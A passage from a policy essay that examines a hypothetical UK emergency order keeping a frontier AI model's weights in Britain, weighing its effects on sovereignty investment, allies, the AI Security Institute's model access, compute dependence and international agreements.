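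An emergency order would also undermine the government's own AI sovereignty plan, because a foreign company has less reason to use British computers if ministers might stop it from moving its model out of the country. The plan is worth £1.1 billion, including £750 million for a national AI supercomputer and domestic chip capabilities, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*.

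Ministers could reply that a laboratory can't move quickly, because the order would stop it from taking the weights and its hundreds of researchers in London won't all agree to move to California. A twelve-month limit and prompt licences for safe transfers would also make the order less alarming to investors. But a parent company can easily choose another country for its next training run, so the order would probably work best the first time ministers used it.

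### Allies and safety research

The American order in June affected Britain. In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at Marks & Clerk, said that export controls usually set out restrictions in advance so that businesses can plan, but this order came with little notice. Mayur Upadhyaya, who runs a software company, said that nationality rules were extremely hard to apply because development teams, suppliers and customers are international. The illustrative order has no nationality rule, but Larkfield would get even less notice than Anthropic did.

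Other British reactions focused on dependence. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) argued that Washington had shown it could withdraw powerful models from service, which threatened Britain's ability to protect its networks. *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) concluded that the UK could not rely on allies. Allies could conclude the same about Britain if it withheld a model they wanted to use.

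*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about access to AI shifting from open politics to the narrower field of national security. A British order would at least need Parliament's approval, but MPs and peers might have to vote without seeing the most important evidence.

The American government could retaliate against an emergency order. The UK has worked with Washington and the AI laboratories to keep the AI Security Institute's pre-release access to the most powerful models, according to Narayan, and the institute has been testing Gemini 4 Argon. If the institute lost access to several American models because of an order on one British model, Britain might understand the dangers of AI less well than before.

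The UK's access to computing capacity is also vulnerable. Researchers at the University of Oxford estimate that the UK hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. They warn that servers in British data centres could become unusable if their foreign owners, or those owners' governments, restricted access. An emergency order might therefore keep Larkfield-5's weights in Slough without ensuring that anyone there could run the model.

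The best reply is to involve allies early. Officials could tell Washington about the order as soon as the minister signed it, share the test results, and offer American government experts a copy under the exception. This would probably satisfy an ally that shared Britain's fears about the model, but it would not satisfy one that wanted its own company to have the commercial benefit.

The list of allies could also hinder future research. The Oxford researchers want Britain to develop advanced AI with other middle powers, including Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Japan and South Korea are outside the EEA and the Five Eyes, and an exception for governments might not cover a joint laboratory anyway. Such a project would need its own licence.

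An international agreement would avoid some of these conflicts. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is taking evidence on a global convention on AI safety in 2027. If a convention obliged countries to control certain weights, ministers could make a lasting order to implement it without relying on the Schedule, though this would take far longer than making an emergency order.

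### Research that continues in Slough

Because the order controls only transfers of weights, Larkfield could keep automating its research in Slough and email the results to Virginia. If ministers mainly feared that nobody could control the next model, keeping the current one in the country would do little to reduce that risk.

Supporters of the order could reply that it would still prevent a second group from using the same weights for the same purpose. It would also keep the most advanced copy within reach of British inspectors and any new British law. Ministers could use the year to pass shutdown powers like those Sobel and Clement-Jones proposed. If they didn't, Larkfield might finish Larkfield-6 before the order on its predecessor expired.
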